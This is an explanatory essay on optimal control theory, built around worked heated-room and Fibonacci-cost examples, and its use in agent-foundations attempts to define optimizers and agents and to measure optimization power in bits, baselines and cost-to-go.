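# Optimal control theory and the definition of optimization and agency

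## What a control problem is, and why it might describe an agent

Optimal control theory is the mathematics of steering a changing system so as to minimize a chosen quantity, called the cost. The system can be a spacecraft, a chemical plant, a power grid or a human arm, and the cost can be fuel, time, distance from a target, or a weighted mixture of these. IEEE's overview *Optimal Control* dates the field in its present form to the late 1950s and the 1960s. Richard Bellman, in the United States, developed dynamic programming, which finds the best actions by working backwards from the end of a task. Lev Pontryagin, in the Soviet Union, developed the maximum principle, a set of conditions that the best path must satisfy. Rudolf Kalman's filter, from the same period, estimates a system's state from noisy measurements.

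Agent foundations is a younger and far smaller field than control theory, and its researchers try to define optimizers and agents precisely. Much of its literature consists of forum posts. Control theorists have spent more than sixty years studying devices that push the world towards some states and away from others, so their field is a natural place to look for the missing definitions.

### A heated room

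Suppose it is 10°C outdoors and the people in a room want it to be 20°C inside. In the engineering terms Boyd gives in *Feedback control systems*, the room is the plant, which is whatever the controller steers. A sensor (the thermometer) measures the plant, an actuator (the heater) acts on it, and the controller turns the sensor's signal into a command for the actuator.

The *state* is everything about the room at one moment that matters for how it goes on. Let the air temperature x be enough for that. In a house with thick walls it would not be, because two rooms at 18°C, one with warm walls and one with cold, have different evenings ahead of them. The *action* u is the heat that the heater supplies over the next hour, in degrees. The *dynamics* are the rule that leads from a state and an action to the next state. If the room loses a fifth of its difference from the outdoors every hour,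 the rule is

x′ = 0.8x + 2 + u + w

where x′ is the temperature an hour later. The last term, w, is the *disturbance*: whatever moves the temperature without the controller's having chosen it, such as an open window or a dozen guests.

The *cost* assigns a number to each hour. Here it is the square of the difference between 20°C and the temperature at the start of the hour, plus one for every degree of heat. The *horizon* is the period over which costs are added up. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action for each state. Lall's *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control* specifies that the policy fixes the action after the current state is known but before the disturbance is. Solving the problem means finding the policy with the lowest expected total cost.

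Now someone opens a window, the room drops to 15°C, and they shut the window. If nothing else disturbs the room, three ways of running the heater give the following results.

| Heater | Start | After 1 h | After 2 h | After 3 h | Cost of the three hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 15 | 14 | 13.2 | 12.56 | 107.24 |
| Always 2 degrees an hour | 15 | 16 | 16.8 | 17.44 | 57.24 |
| 2 degrees, plus 0.4 for each degree below 20 | 15 | 18 | 19.2 | 19.68 | 38.76 |

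With the heater off, the room follows its *passive dynamics*, the way a system evolves when nothing steers it, and drifts towards 10°C. Constant heating is *open-loop control*, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) defines as a fixed sequence of actions that ignores the observed states. It adds two degrees an hour, exactly what a room at 20°C loses, so it holds the room at that temperature until something unplanned happens. The third heater uses *feedback*, or closed-loop control, in which its action depends on the temperature. Putting its rule into the dynamics gives a new law of motion, x′ = 0.4x + 12. The room now settles at 20°C, and 60% of any gap closes within an hour, compared with 20% under constant heating.

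In an undisturbed room at 20°C the second and third heaters do the same thing, hour after hour. Only a disturbance tells them apart.

The choice of horizon also affects which policy is optimal. None of these policies is optimal over three hours, because heat supplied in the third hour only affects a temperature that the cost doesn't include. Switching the feedback heater off for that hour cuts its cost from 38.76 to 36.44 and lets the room cool to 17.36°C. The usual remedies are to add a cost on the final state or to use an infinite horizon. *Optimal Control Theory* (Todorov, 2006) handles an infinite horizon by either discounting later costs or minimizing the average cost per unit of time.

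All this assumes *full observation*, where the controller reads the state directly, but usually it cannot. The thermometer may be a degree out, and no sensor measures the warmth of the walls. Under *partial observation*, the policy has to work from the history of readings and actions, which it can summarize as a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a two-step update in which the controller uses the dynamics to project the old belief forward, then corrects it with the new reading by Bayes's rule. Suppose the projected belief gives a 10% probability that a window is open, and a sudden drop on the thermometer has a probability of 80% if the window is open and 10% if it is shut. After such a drop, the probability that the window is open is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%.

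### Costs, rewards and utilities

When there are finitely many states and actions and the transitions are random, Todorov calls the problem a *Markov decision process*. For example, the room could be cold, comfortable or hot, the heater could be on or off, and a table of probabilities could replace the equation. If the room is cold and the heater is on, there might be a 70% chance that the room is comfortable an hour later and a 30% chance that it is still cold. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The term is used loosely, and Stanford University's *Stochastic DP, value iteration, policy iteration* (2026) applies it to the general problem, with a disturbance in place of the table.

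Much of the remaining difference in vocabulary comes from the field a researcher trained in. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a policy from trial and reward, maximizes rewards, while control theory minimizes costs. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) equates an agent with a controller, an environment with a system, and a reward with the opposite of a cost.

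Cost, then, is utility with its sign reversed. It is narrower than utility because a control cost is normally a sum over time steps, while a utility can be assigned to a whole history at once. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, as Levine presents it, preferences between gambles that obey four consistency axioms determine a utility function except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary. The same is true of costs, so doubling every cost in the room example doesn't change which policy is best. The figure 38.76 therefore means little by itself. It doesn't show that the heater is a stronger optimizer than a chess program with a cost of 50, and comparing the two requires some other unit.

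### Surprise, measured in bits

Information theory measures surprise in bits, a unit that does not depend on anyone's preferences. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits, so heads on a fair coin has a surprise of 1 bit. *Entropy* is the average surprise of a distribution. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, less than half the fair coin's, because most tosses go as expected.

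*Mutual information* measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. If someone reports the result wrongly one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain after the report, so the report carries 0.53 bits of information about the toss.

*KL divergence* measures how far one distribution departs from another. For distributions r and s it is

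KL(r‖s) = Σ r(z) log [r(z)/s(z)]

and Levine reads it as the mean excess surprise of an observer who believes s when the samples really come from r. Someone who takes the nine-in-ten coin for a fair one pays 0.53 bits a toss for the mistake. The match with the previous figure has a reason. Mutual information is the average KL divergence of the belief after a report from the belief before it, and each report moves the belief from even odds to nine in ten. The order matters, though: taking a fair coin for the nine-in-ten one costs 0.74 bits. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat; one bit is about 0.69 nats.)

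In the room, entropy measures how spread out the temperature's distribution is, and mutual information measures how much the thermometer reading reduces uncertainty about the state. KL divergence measures how far the heater shifts the probabilities from those under the passive dynamics. If the unheated room is comfortable on half of all mornings and the heated room on nine in ten, the divergence is 0.53 bits. A faulty heater that made the room uncomfortable on nine mornings in ten would produce the same divergence, so a measure of optimization also has to take preferences into account.

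### Two questions about physical systems

Researchers in agent foundations want to know which physical systems are optimizers or agents, and how strongly a given one optimizes.

*Defining optimization*, a statement of open problems from the research group Dovetail, says that optimization has no accepted formal definition and that people tend to feel they know an optimizing system when they see one. The companion piece, *Defining agents*, has the harder aim of finding a criterion that would also locate the agent within the system.

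Whether a thermostat counts as an agent is disputed. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) notes that some approaches in artificial intelligence count it as one. Russell and Norvig's textbook classification starts with "simple reflex agents", which apply fixed rules to what they currently sense. The paper itself prefers a more demanding notion based on utility. Levine treats agency as a matter of degree, with the thermostat near the bottom, and offers a test that shows why it belongs there. The test is to connect the thermostat's output to an air conditioner, which in the heated-room example turns +u into −u. Under the same feedback rule, the temperature now falls from 20°C to 16, then to 11.2, then to 5.4, because the air conditioner works harder as the room gets colder. To keep succeeding after such a change, a system would need some way of tracking what its actions do.

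*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines optimization without referring to a controller. Under this definition, an optimizing system tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations (its basin of attraction) into a small set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a weak example. A program that computes the square root of two by repeated small corrections also qualifies, because it will still converge if someone overwrites its current estimate while it runs. A building site together with its crew qualifies too, because the crew will replace a wall that someone removes overnight.

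The heated room shows how broad this definition is. The feedback heater brings the room back to 20°C from any starting temperature. The open-loop heater does too, because a warm room leaks heat faster than a cool one, but it takes longer. Dovetail is inclined to accept this result, counting even simple attractors as optimizers and reserving "agent" for a more interesting class. That seems defensible, but the label "optimizer" then no longer separates a thermostat from a leaky room, so that distinction depends on the answer to the second question.

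In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed measuring the strength of optimization in bits, by how improbable an outcome at least as good would have been without any optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) describes the hope behind such proposals, which is that optimization might be measurable on one scale across very different settings, as information is in bits.

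Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, doubts that one notion of optimization covers every case. A selection process, such as an algorithm that tries many designs and outputs the best, works through an explicit space of possibilities, so its result can be compared with the others. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, takes only one path, so calling its success improbable requires saying what would have happened otherwise. Its goal also may not be written down anywhere inside it. Demski still thinks one could invent a measure of "control power" that would rate a bottle cap very low, because it has no real sensors or actuators, and a thermostat-like device high, whether or not the device searches through options.

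### What control theory offers, and what it assumes

Control theory is a good starting point for such a measure because it defines exactly some ideas that the debate over agency tends to use loosely. Steering is the difference a policy makes to the dynamics. In the room example, the policy changes the dynamics from 0.8x + 2 to 0.4x + 12. Difficulty is the *cost-to-go*, the expected future cost from a given state under the best policy, which Bellman's equation relates to the costs-to-go of the states that can follow. Reach is *controllability*, whether the available actions can bring the system from any state to any other. The room is not controllable in this sense with only a heater, because no policy can bring it below 10°C on a 10°C day.

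The last example concerns every possible controller of that room, including ones nobody has built. *Historical Introduction*, a textbook chapter on control for physicists, describes this study of what control can and cannot accomplish as one of the subject's two sides, the other being its practical uses. The theory applies as readily to organisms as to machines. The chapter's example is the human body, which has to keep its core temperature between 27 and 44°C to survive.

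*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) uses control theory to define five levels of agency for AI systems inside feedback loops, from fixed control laws up to systems that assemble their own control architecture and objectives while running. The scale tracks how much of the loop a system has the authority to change, not how well it steers. A missile with a fixed guidance law would sit at the bottom even if it hit its target every time.

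Control engineers normally start with two things that a theory of agency has to explain, one of which is the cost. In the standard linear problem, as Vernade and colleagues describe it, the designer first chooses the weights that trade deviation from the target against effort. A tree has no designer to choose a cost for it. One can always construct a cost after the fact by assigning zero to exactly what the system did and one to everything else, but by that standard a rock is an optimal controller. Dovetail lists a version of this problem among the difficult cases that a good definition must resolve.

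Engineers also start by separating the controller from the plant, which is the system being controlled. In the room example, the boundary runs along the thermostat's wires, and nobody disputes it. But Flint points out that for a growing tree it makes no sense to ask which part does the optimizing and which part is optimized. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) raises the same difficulty for agents in general, since they are physical systems inside the world they act on, and their parts can be modified like any others.

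## Optimization power counted in bits, and the baseline it needs

Yudkowsky's measure of optimization uses only a ranking of outcomes from worst to best and a baseline for how likely each would be without an optimizer, so it does not depend on the arbitrary zero point and unit of a cost function.

Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) shows how to calculate optimization power for a finite set of outcomes ranked by the optimizer's preferences. The calculation starts with the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one that occurred, including that one. This share is the chance that a random pick would do at least as well, and minus its base-2 logarithm is the optimization power in bits. For the second best of eight outcomes, the share is 2/8 and the power is 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits and the worst 0. Each extra bit halves the share, so an optimizer with 20 bits of power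 can reach an outcome in about the top one-millionth.

Outcomes that tie get the same score. Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, ranks the eight results of three coin tosses by the number of heads. Three heads score 3 bits. Two heads score only 1 bit, because half of the results have at least two heads. One head scores 0.19 bits.

Counting treats all outcomes as equally likely, and they seldom are. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore replaces the count with a *default distribution* p, the probabilities of the outcomes in the absence of the optimizer:

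OP(x) = −log₂ Σ p(y), summed over every outcome y at least as good as x

If an unheated room is comfortable on half of all mornings, a comfortable morning scores 1 bit. In a climate where the unheated room is comfortable one morning in sixteen, the same comfort scores 4 bits.

An action can usually lead to several outcomes, so its score is the average of their scores, weighted by probability. A heater that makes the room comfortable on nine mornings in ten scores 0.9 bits, and a faulty one that makes it comfortable on one in ten scores 0.1. The KL divergence from the unheated room was 0.53 bits for both, so adding a ranking separates two heaters that KL divergence could not. Leaving the heater off scores 0.5 bits rather than zero, because half the mornings are comfortable anyway. An action scores zero only if it is certain to produce the worst outcome.

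Altair prefers to measure the change between two states, which is the difference between their scores. Moving from the fifth best of eight equally likely states to the second best scores log₂(5/2), or 1.32 bits, and staying in the same state scores zero. A companion piece, *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023), also subtracts the average change over other starting states of the same system, so that a general upward drift doesn't add to the score.

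### Difficulty and value

Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, objects that the bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. An AI is nothing to fear if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but barely better. A commenter replied that this gap between difficulty and value is a property of the problem. If solutions are worth between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99, then after the first bit, further optimization can add at most 0.01.

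Bits of optimization power don't measure computational difficulty. One commenter compares finding a number that gives a required sum when added to another with finding truth values that satisfy a logical formula. The two tasks can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed, but the first takes a single subtraction and nobody knows an efficient general method for the second. Yudkowsky responds by distinguishing optimization power from intelligence, which he defines as optimization power divided by the resources used. Exhaustive search with unlimited time therefore has enormous power but very little intelligence.

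The ranking causes more problems when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose that by default a room is equally likely to be cold, cool or comfortable, and that its occupants assign these outcomes utilities of 0, 3 and 4.

| Heater | Chance of cold, cool, comfortable | Expected utility | Expected bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2.33 | 0.72 |
| Steady | 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 0.58 |
| Erratic | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 2 | 0.79 |

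The numbers for the steady and erratic heaters come from a counterexample in *Optimisation Measures* (2023), the sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. Ranking the heaters by average bits reverses their ranking by expected utility, because averaging the bits treats them as utilities. The three outcomes score 0, 0.58 and 1.58 bits, which puts a cool room closer to a cold one than to a comfortable one, and this doesn't match the occupants' preferences.

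### Trying to put the utilities back

The measure could instead use utilities. A utility function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so the score must stay the same when someone multiplies every utility by a positive number or adds a constant to them all.

Altair (2012), in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, tried dividing the rate of change of expected utility by the absolute value of expected utility. Multiplying every utility by a positive constant leaves this measure unchanged, but adding a constant changes it. For example, a rise from 10 to 15 is a gain of 50%, but if every utility is 90 higher, the rise is from 100 to 105, a gain of 5%. Wentworth's way of expressing utility in bits has the opposite fault, since doubling the utilities doubles the bits.

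*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring every utility from that of the worst outcome. The score is then minus the log of the share of default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Rescaling or shifting the utilities no longer changes the score. In the example, the comfortable room contributes 4/7 of the total and scores 0.81 bits. The cool room scores 0, and would still score 0 if its utility were 3.99, because the worst of the three outcomes contributes nothing and the cool and comfortable rooms together always contribute the whole total. The repair was meant to give more credit to a second-best outcome that is nearly as good as the best, but it fails to do so in the simplest case.

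The score also depends on outcomes that cannot happen. Adding an imaginary outcome with a terrible utility and no chance of occurring raises the score, although both posts state that it makes the score as low as one likes. With an extra outcome worth −1,000, the comfortable room's score rises from 0.81 to 1.58 bits and the cool room's from 0 to 0.58. These are the scores from the ranking alone. The utilities have almost no influence because every real outcome is now about a thousand units above the worst, so the difference between 3 and 4 hardly affects the score.

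### Six requirements that lead back to expected utility

*Optimisation Measures* asks which scores could meet a full list of requirements. The score depends on the default distribution, the distribution that the action produces and the utility function, and six of the requirements are formal:

- It varies continuously with all three.
- Multiplying the utilities by a positive number doesn't change it.
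- Adding a constant to the utilities doesn't change it.
- It is zero if the action leaves expected utility at its default level.
- Between two actions, the one with the higher expected utility has the higher score.
- The score of a random mixture of two actions is the average of their scores, weighted by their probabilities.

The last of these, *convex-linearity*, lets individual outcomes have their own scores, just as individual events have surprises that average to entropy. A seventh, informal requirement is that the measure be interesting and not weird.

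The post proves that the six formal requirements can all be met only if the score is expected utility, with some choice of zero and unit. Convex-linearity makes the score an average of numbers attached to the outcomes. The rule about higher expected utility means that these averages rank all gambles in the same order as expected utility does. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, two utility functions that rank all gambles the same way can differ only in zero and unit. The default's expected utility fixes the zero, so only the unit remains to be chosen. Dividing the gain by the gap between comfortable and cold, for example, gives the steady heater +0.17 and the erratic one −0.08.

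The post's full title calls this an impossibility, which is a little strong, since the text claims only moderately strong evidence for it. A unit that depended subtly on the default and the utilities might still be interesting. A commenter on the earlier post had proposed such a unit, the standard deviation of utility under the default distribution. With this unit, the steady heater scores +0.39 and the erratic one −0.20, and imaginary outcomes don't affect the scores. The unit fails if the default is certain, because the standard deviation is then zero. Otherwise it looks usable, though it doesn't measure optimization in bits and adds little to expected utility.

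Scott Garrabrant's proposal, which the post describes, drops convex-linearity. It measures disturbance without regard to goals, as the KL divergence of the default distribution from the new one. An action's score is the *least* disturbance that would have achieved at least the same expected utility. For the steady heater, the smallest disturbance that gives an expected utility of 3 shifts the chances of cold, cool and comfortable to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so the score is 0.14 bits. Any disturbance beyond that doesn't raise the score. If an action lowers expected utility, its score is minus the least disturbance needed to get back to a distribution as good as the default, so the erratic heater scores −0.02 bits. Leaving the heater off scores 0, so the three heaters are finally ranked in the right order.

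According to the post, this proposal meets the other five formal requirements but gives no score for a single outcome. It meets them for gains, but among losses a higher expected utility can go with a lower score. A heater that made the room cold with probability 0.32 and cool with probability 0.68 would have an expected utility of 2.04, slightly better than the erratic heater's 2, yet it would score −0.04 bits against −0.02. It is also awkward that a heater certain to make the room comfortable would score infinitely many bits, because the divergence is infinite whenever the new distribution rules out something that the default allows. Taking the divergence in the other order would give 1.58 bits, the same as the ranking gives.

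One reader rejected the requirements themselves. Someone who wants money can take a menial job or commit an armed robbery that brings in less. The rule about expected utility counts the job as more optimization, although the robbery is harder to carry out. The reply was that one may want to credit only *useful* optimization. I don't think either side is confused, because difficulty and desirability are different quantities, and anyone using a single number has to favour one of them.

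### Optimization without utilities

Altair has since taken the opposite approach and dropped utilities from the definition of optimization. In the 2023 drafts, a system optimizes when its state moves up some ordering over time. This definition doesn't require a mind that prefers the ordering, or a division of the system into an optimizer and an environment. Natural selection and balls rolling into basins both qualify.

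Agents are a special kind of optimizer that needs utilities, because they choose between gambles. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair describes an agent that ranks five states A < B < C < D < E and is now in C. One action leads to B with a probability of 30% and to D with 70%. Another leads to A with 40% and to E with 60%. The ordering doesn't determine which action is better, so the agent has to put a number on how much better E is than D. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, doesn't involve such choices, since it only follows the slope downwards.

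*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) replies that most real environments are random for practical purposes, so comparing two optimizers means comparing gambles. Altair's bits could supply the numbers that an ordering lacks, but the problem then becomes maximizing expected reward, which the ordering was supposed to avoid. The table of heaters shows how poorly bits can serve this purpose. The paper's objection to ranking optimizers by an ordering alone is serious, but it is weaker against using an ordering to define an optimizer, which was Altair's main aim.

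### Selection, control and the missing baseline

All of these measures except the simple count need a default distribution, and the count needs a list of possibilities. Under Demski's distinction in *Selection vs Control*, a selection process supplies such a list, but a controller does not because it takes only one path.

Demski tries several ways of making the distinction between selection and control exact, and finds exceptions to each. Selection usually has easy, accurate feedback on every option, but a game-playing program searches well with rough evaluations, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Another test is whether every step matters, as in control, or only the final output. This correctly classes a gambler who is learning which slot machine pays best as a controller, because each try costs money. But it fails for natural selection, which is plainly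 a selection process even though every step of it happens for real.

A chess program both selects among moves inside its own model of the game and controls the course of one actual game. A program that searched thoroughly with a bad evaluation function could score many bits as a selector and still lose every game.

For a pure controller, someone has to specify what "without the optimizer" means. Altair's 2012 post lists some options: the optimizer's matter is gone, it is there but inactive, or it never existed. It is hard even to say what removing evolution or a forest fire would involve. The choice can determine the whole result. Suppose a feedback heater keeps a room at 20°C on a 10°C day with no disturbances. If the default is constant heating that also keeps the room at 20°C, the heater scores 0 bits. If the default is no heating, it scores infinitely many bits, because the unheated room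 has no chance of staying at 20°C.

A commenter on the 2012 post suggested random output as a universal default. For an AI that acts only through a network cable, this default would make every possible signal equally likely. It would separate optimization from physical power, so a prisoner wouldn't count as a weaker optimizer for being locked up. Altair objected that random output can be very destructive. A car with random controls swerves into things, while a car with no driver stays still, so even a parked car would appear to be optimizing when compared with a random default.

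In control problems, the engineer avoids the question by writing down the passive dynamics at the start. This works only when everyone already agrees which part is the controller. Demski makes the general point in a passage quoted under *Optimisation Measures*, using Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport. The visitor can't predict the turns but can predict the arrival. The arrival would be surprising under a default in which the friend turns at random, but the visitor doesn't believe that default, because they expect a competent driver to get there by whatever route. To construct the default, one has to forget the driver's competence and keep every other belief, which requires knowing where the agent is. Demski concludes that one can use the measure to check a candidate agent but not to find one.

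### An observer who knows everything

Garrett Baker raised a different worry under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. If optimization is surprise, then learning how a system works should make its output less optimized. A programmer who knows where an algorithm will end up should then no longer regard it as an optimizer, and someone who knew everything would not regard anything as an optimizer.

Altair replied that the surprise is conditional on there being no optimizer. An observer who knows there is one can still work out how surprising the outcome would be without it. Altair also separated the measure from the definition. Bits measure the amount of optimization but don't define it, just as an object has length but "a thing that has length" doesn't define an object.

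An example from the same discussion supports the reply. Someone thinks a room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without a tidying robot. The robot tidies it and scores 11 bits. Being certain about the robot doesn't reduce this score, because it depends only on the person's beliefs about the room without the robot.

But the observer's beliefs can also become more exact. If the observer comes to think that the chance was one in a million, the same work by the robot scores 20 bits. If the observer knows for certain that the room would have stayed untidy, it scores infinitely many. With full knowledge of a deterministic world, every improvement on the default therefore scores infinity. The robot still counts as an optimizer, contrary to Baker's fear, but the score can no longer rank improvements. A finite score needs some spread in the default outcomes. The discussion suggests a controlled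 experiment that compares the same messy room with and without the robot. Repeating it over many different rooms would supply the spread, though someone would still have to choose the rooms.

The conditional reading also limits what a high score proves. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky treats highly optimized events as strong evidence of an optimizer. A commenter compared this to a mistake people make with p-values. Suppose any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome of 10 bits has a 1 in 1,024 chance by default, yet it is evidence against an optimizer, which would have done far better. The observer needs to know how probable the outcome is both with and without an optimizer.

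The preferences attributed to a system are uncertain too. Any string of thirty coin tosses would be the top choice of a mind that wanted exactly that string. Yudkowsky guards against this by asking whether describing a system's preferences and power shortens the total description of what it does. For a coin that always lands heads, "it wants heads" is no shorter than "it always lands heads", so this test gives no reason to attribute a goal to the coin. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure that can be applied with a known utility function or with a class of candidate functions.

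## Cost-to-go as a measure of distance from a goal

The cost-to-go of a state is the expected total future cost from that state under the best policy. A low cost-to-go means that the goal is near. In a maze where each step costs 1 until the exit, the cost-to-go of a square is the length of the shortest path out, so two adjacent squares separated by a wall can have costs-to-go of 3 and 40. The cost-to-go depends only on the dynamics and the cost, whereas measuring optimization power in bits requires a default distribution, which someone has to choose for a controller.

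### The Bellman equation

A controller that minimizes only the cost of the current step will usually do badly, because the action with the lowest immediate cost may lead to high costs later. But Todorov (2009) points out in *Efficient computation of optimal actions* that the number of possible futures grows exponentially with time. With ten actions to choose from at each step and twenty steps to go, there are 10²⁰ sequences of actions to compare.

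Bellman's way round this starts by splitting the total cost in two. Write ℓ(x, u) for the immediate cost of taking action u in state x, and v(x) for the cost-to-go. After the action, the system is in some next state x′. By the definition of a state, the best continuation from x′ doesn't depend on how the system got there, and its expected cost is v(x′). The best total after action u is therefore ℓ(x, u) plus the expected value of v(x′). Choosing the best u gives the *Bellman equation*:

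v(x) = min over u of { ℓ(x, u) + E[v(x′)] }

Todorov describes the cost-to-go, v, as compressing all the relevant information about the future. A controller that knows v can act optimally by looking one step ahead and picking the action with the lowest sum of immediate cost and cost-to-go from the next state. For a problem with twenty steps, a hundred states and ten actions per state, computing v backwards from the last step takes 20,000 evaluations, one for each action in each state at each step.

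The compression also loses a lot of information. A cost-to-go of 40 could come from forty steps with a cost of 1 each or from a single step with a cost of 40, and it doesn't specify the route. To choose an action, the controller also needs the dynamics, which determine where each action leads.

### A worked example

Let the state x be a number and the target be zero. The dynamics are x′ = x + u, so the state stays where it is unless the controller moves it, and each step costs x² + u².

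In *A Simple Optimal Control Sequence in Terms of Fibonacci Numbers* (1972), McCausland solved this problem by working backwards. If one step is left and the state must end at zero, the action has to be −x, and the cost is 2x². With two steps left, the controller minimizes x² + u² + 2(x + u)². The best action is then −⅔x, and the cost is (5/3)x². With three steps left, the cost is (13/8)x². The coefficients 2/1, 5/3 and 13/8 are ratios of neighbouring Fibonacci numbers, and they approach the golden ratio, 1.618. If the state may end anywhere, the coefficients are 1, 3/2 and 8/5, which approach the same number from below.

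With infinitely many steps left, the coefficient no longer changes from one step to the next. Putting v(x) = Px² into the Bellman equation gives

Px² = min over u of { x² + u² + P(x + u)² }

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −[P/(1 + P)]x. Substituting this back gives P = 1 + P/(1 + P), or P² = P + 1, whose positive solution is 1.618. So the cost-to-go is 1.618x², the best action is −0.618x, and each step multiplies the state by 0.382. Starting from 10, the controller does the following:

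| Step | State | Action | Cost of the step | Cost-to-go before the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −6.18 | 138.20 | 161.80 |
| 2 | 3.82 | −2.36 | 20.16 | 23.61 |
| 3 | 1.46 | −0.90 | 2.94 | 3.44 |
| 4 | 0.56 | −0.34 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

A controller that minimized only the current step's cost would never act. It would incur a cost of 100 at every step, so after two steps its total would already exceed the best policy's total over all steps. Jumping straight to zero gives a total cost of 200, which is also higher than the best policy's.

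The distance depends on the weight given to effort as well as on the target, so the same state is further from the same goal when effort is weighted more heavily. Byström, Lystad and Nyman (2010), in *Using Generalized Fibonacci Sequences for Solving the One-Dimensional LQR Problem*, solve a general version with separate weights on the state and the action. If the weight on u² is twice what it was before, their formula gives a cost-to-go of 2x² and a best action of −0.5x. If it is twelve times what it was, the cost-to-go is 4x² and the best action is −0.25x.

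### Why the path converges

In the table, each cost-to-go is the one before it minus the cost of the step between them. This is the Bellman equation rearranged as v(x′) = v(x) − ℓ(x, u), which holds when u is the best action and nothing is random. Until the state reaches zero, every step has a positive cost, so the cost-to-go keeps falling. *An Inverse Optimality Method to Solve a Class of Optimal Control Problems* (2010) shows that in continuous time, the cost-to-go falls at the rate at which the system incurs cost.

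A *Lyapunov function* is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and it falls steadily along every path. Finding one proves that the system converges, with no need to calculate the paths. Lyapunov functions are usually hard to find, but solving an optimal control problem also produces one.

A Lyapunov function is evidence that a policy converges, but not that it is optimal, because suboptimal policies can have Lyapunov functions too. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions on the cost, the total future cost of a given policy is a Lyapunov function for that policy. For example, the low-gain policy u = −0.1x has a total future cost of 5.32x², more than three times the minimum, yet this total also falls at every step.

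Optimality does not guarantee convergence either. If the cost puts no weight on the state, the best policy is to do nothing and the cost-to-go is zero everywhere. Heavy discounting can even make the cost-to-go grow under the optimal policy. Suppose the state doubles at each step without control, so that x′ = 2x + u, and each step of delay cuts the weight of a cost to a tenth. The best policy then lets the state grow by 73% and the cost-to-go triple at each step. It does so because the discounted cost of this growth is lower than the cost of the control needed to stop it.

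*Trajectory-Regularized Stochastic Optimal Control via KL Divergence* (2026) gives a condition that rules this out for noisy systems in continuous time. Far from the target, the running cost must exceed the discount rate times the cost-to-go by a sufficient margin. The cost-to-go then falls on average until the state is near the target, but noise keeps the state from settling there. If a random disturbance with variance 1 is added at every step of the worked example, 1.618x² falls on average only while the state is more than 1.08 from zero.

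### Optimizing systems and balls in bowls

Each part of Flint's definition of an optimizing system has an exact counterpart in terms of the cost-to-go, at least when costs are undiscounted and there is no noise. The basin of attraction is the set of states with a finite cost-to-go, and the target is the set where it is zero. A perturbation raises the cost-to-go, which then starts falling again. If something knocks the state from 0.56 back to 10, the values in the table repeat.

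A basin has an edge, and in *The ground of optimization* a system pushed beyond it "dies". Suppose the state doubles at each step and the action can't exceed 1 in either direction. A controller can bring the state back from 0.9 but not from 1.1, because the doubling then adds more than the action can remove. Raising the limit on the action to 5 moves the edge from 1 to 5.

The definition excludes a satellite, which stays in its new orbit after a push, and a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but doesn't bring back a molecule that has escaped. It also excludes some things most people would call optimizers, such as a program that finds the minimum of a function by solving an equation in a single pass, because the program can't correct an error introduced halfway through.

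A ball in a bowl does qualify if there is some friction, because its energy (from height and motion) is then a Lyapunov function. Without friction, the ball would roll back and forth forever. Friction is needed because the basic laws of physics are reversible, so they can't merge many starting states of the whole world into a few. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025) explains that a system reducing disorder in one place has to make up for it somewhere else, for example by releasing heat into the environment. Only parts of the world can therefore have basins, which fits Flint's view that the universe as a whole is at best an extremely weak optimizing system.

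Now put the ball in honey, so that it creeps towards the bottom and covers 61.8% of the remaining distance each second. It follows the law x′ = 0.382x, and its positions are those in the "State" column above. The quantity 1.618x² falls along its path just as it did for the controller. Nothing in the path shows that the controller is minimizing a cost and the ball is not. (Working back from behaviour to a cost is the problem of inverse optimal control.)

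Flint separates such cases by degree, comparing a ball alone in a valley with a ball and a robot programmed to move it to the bottom. In both systems, the ball returns to the bottom after a push. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, only the robot can get the ball past it. The robot also makes the system *retargetable*, because a microscopic change to its code could make it push the ball to the top of the valley instead, while no microscopic change to the ball alone would send it there.

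A review under Flint's post objects that the perturbation clause is redundant. Pushing a system to another point in its basin is the same as starting it there, so the definition describes what mathematicians already call an attractor. The objection is correct if the state includes everything, including barriers and robots. Flint acknowledges that the definition is close to that of an attractor, and the useful part of the proposal is probably its list of ways attractors differ.

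### Paying now to save later

Unlike the ball in honey, the controller incurs an extra cost to get closer to its goal. Its first step costs 138.2, compared with 100 for doing nothing. The extra 38.2 reduces the cost-to-go after that step from 161.8 to 23.6. Perhaps agents differ from objects like the ball in that they accept a higher immediate cost for a lower cost-to-go.

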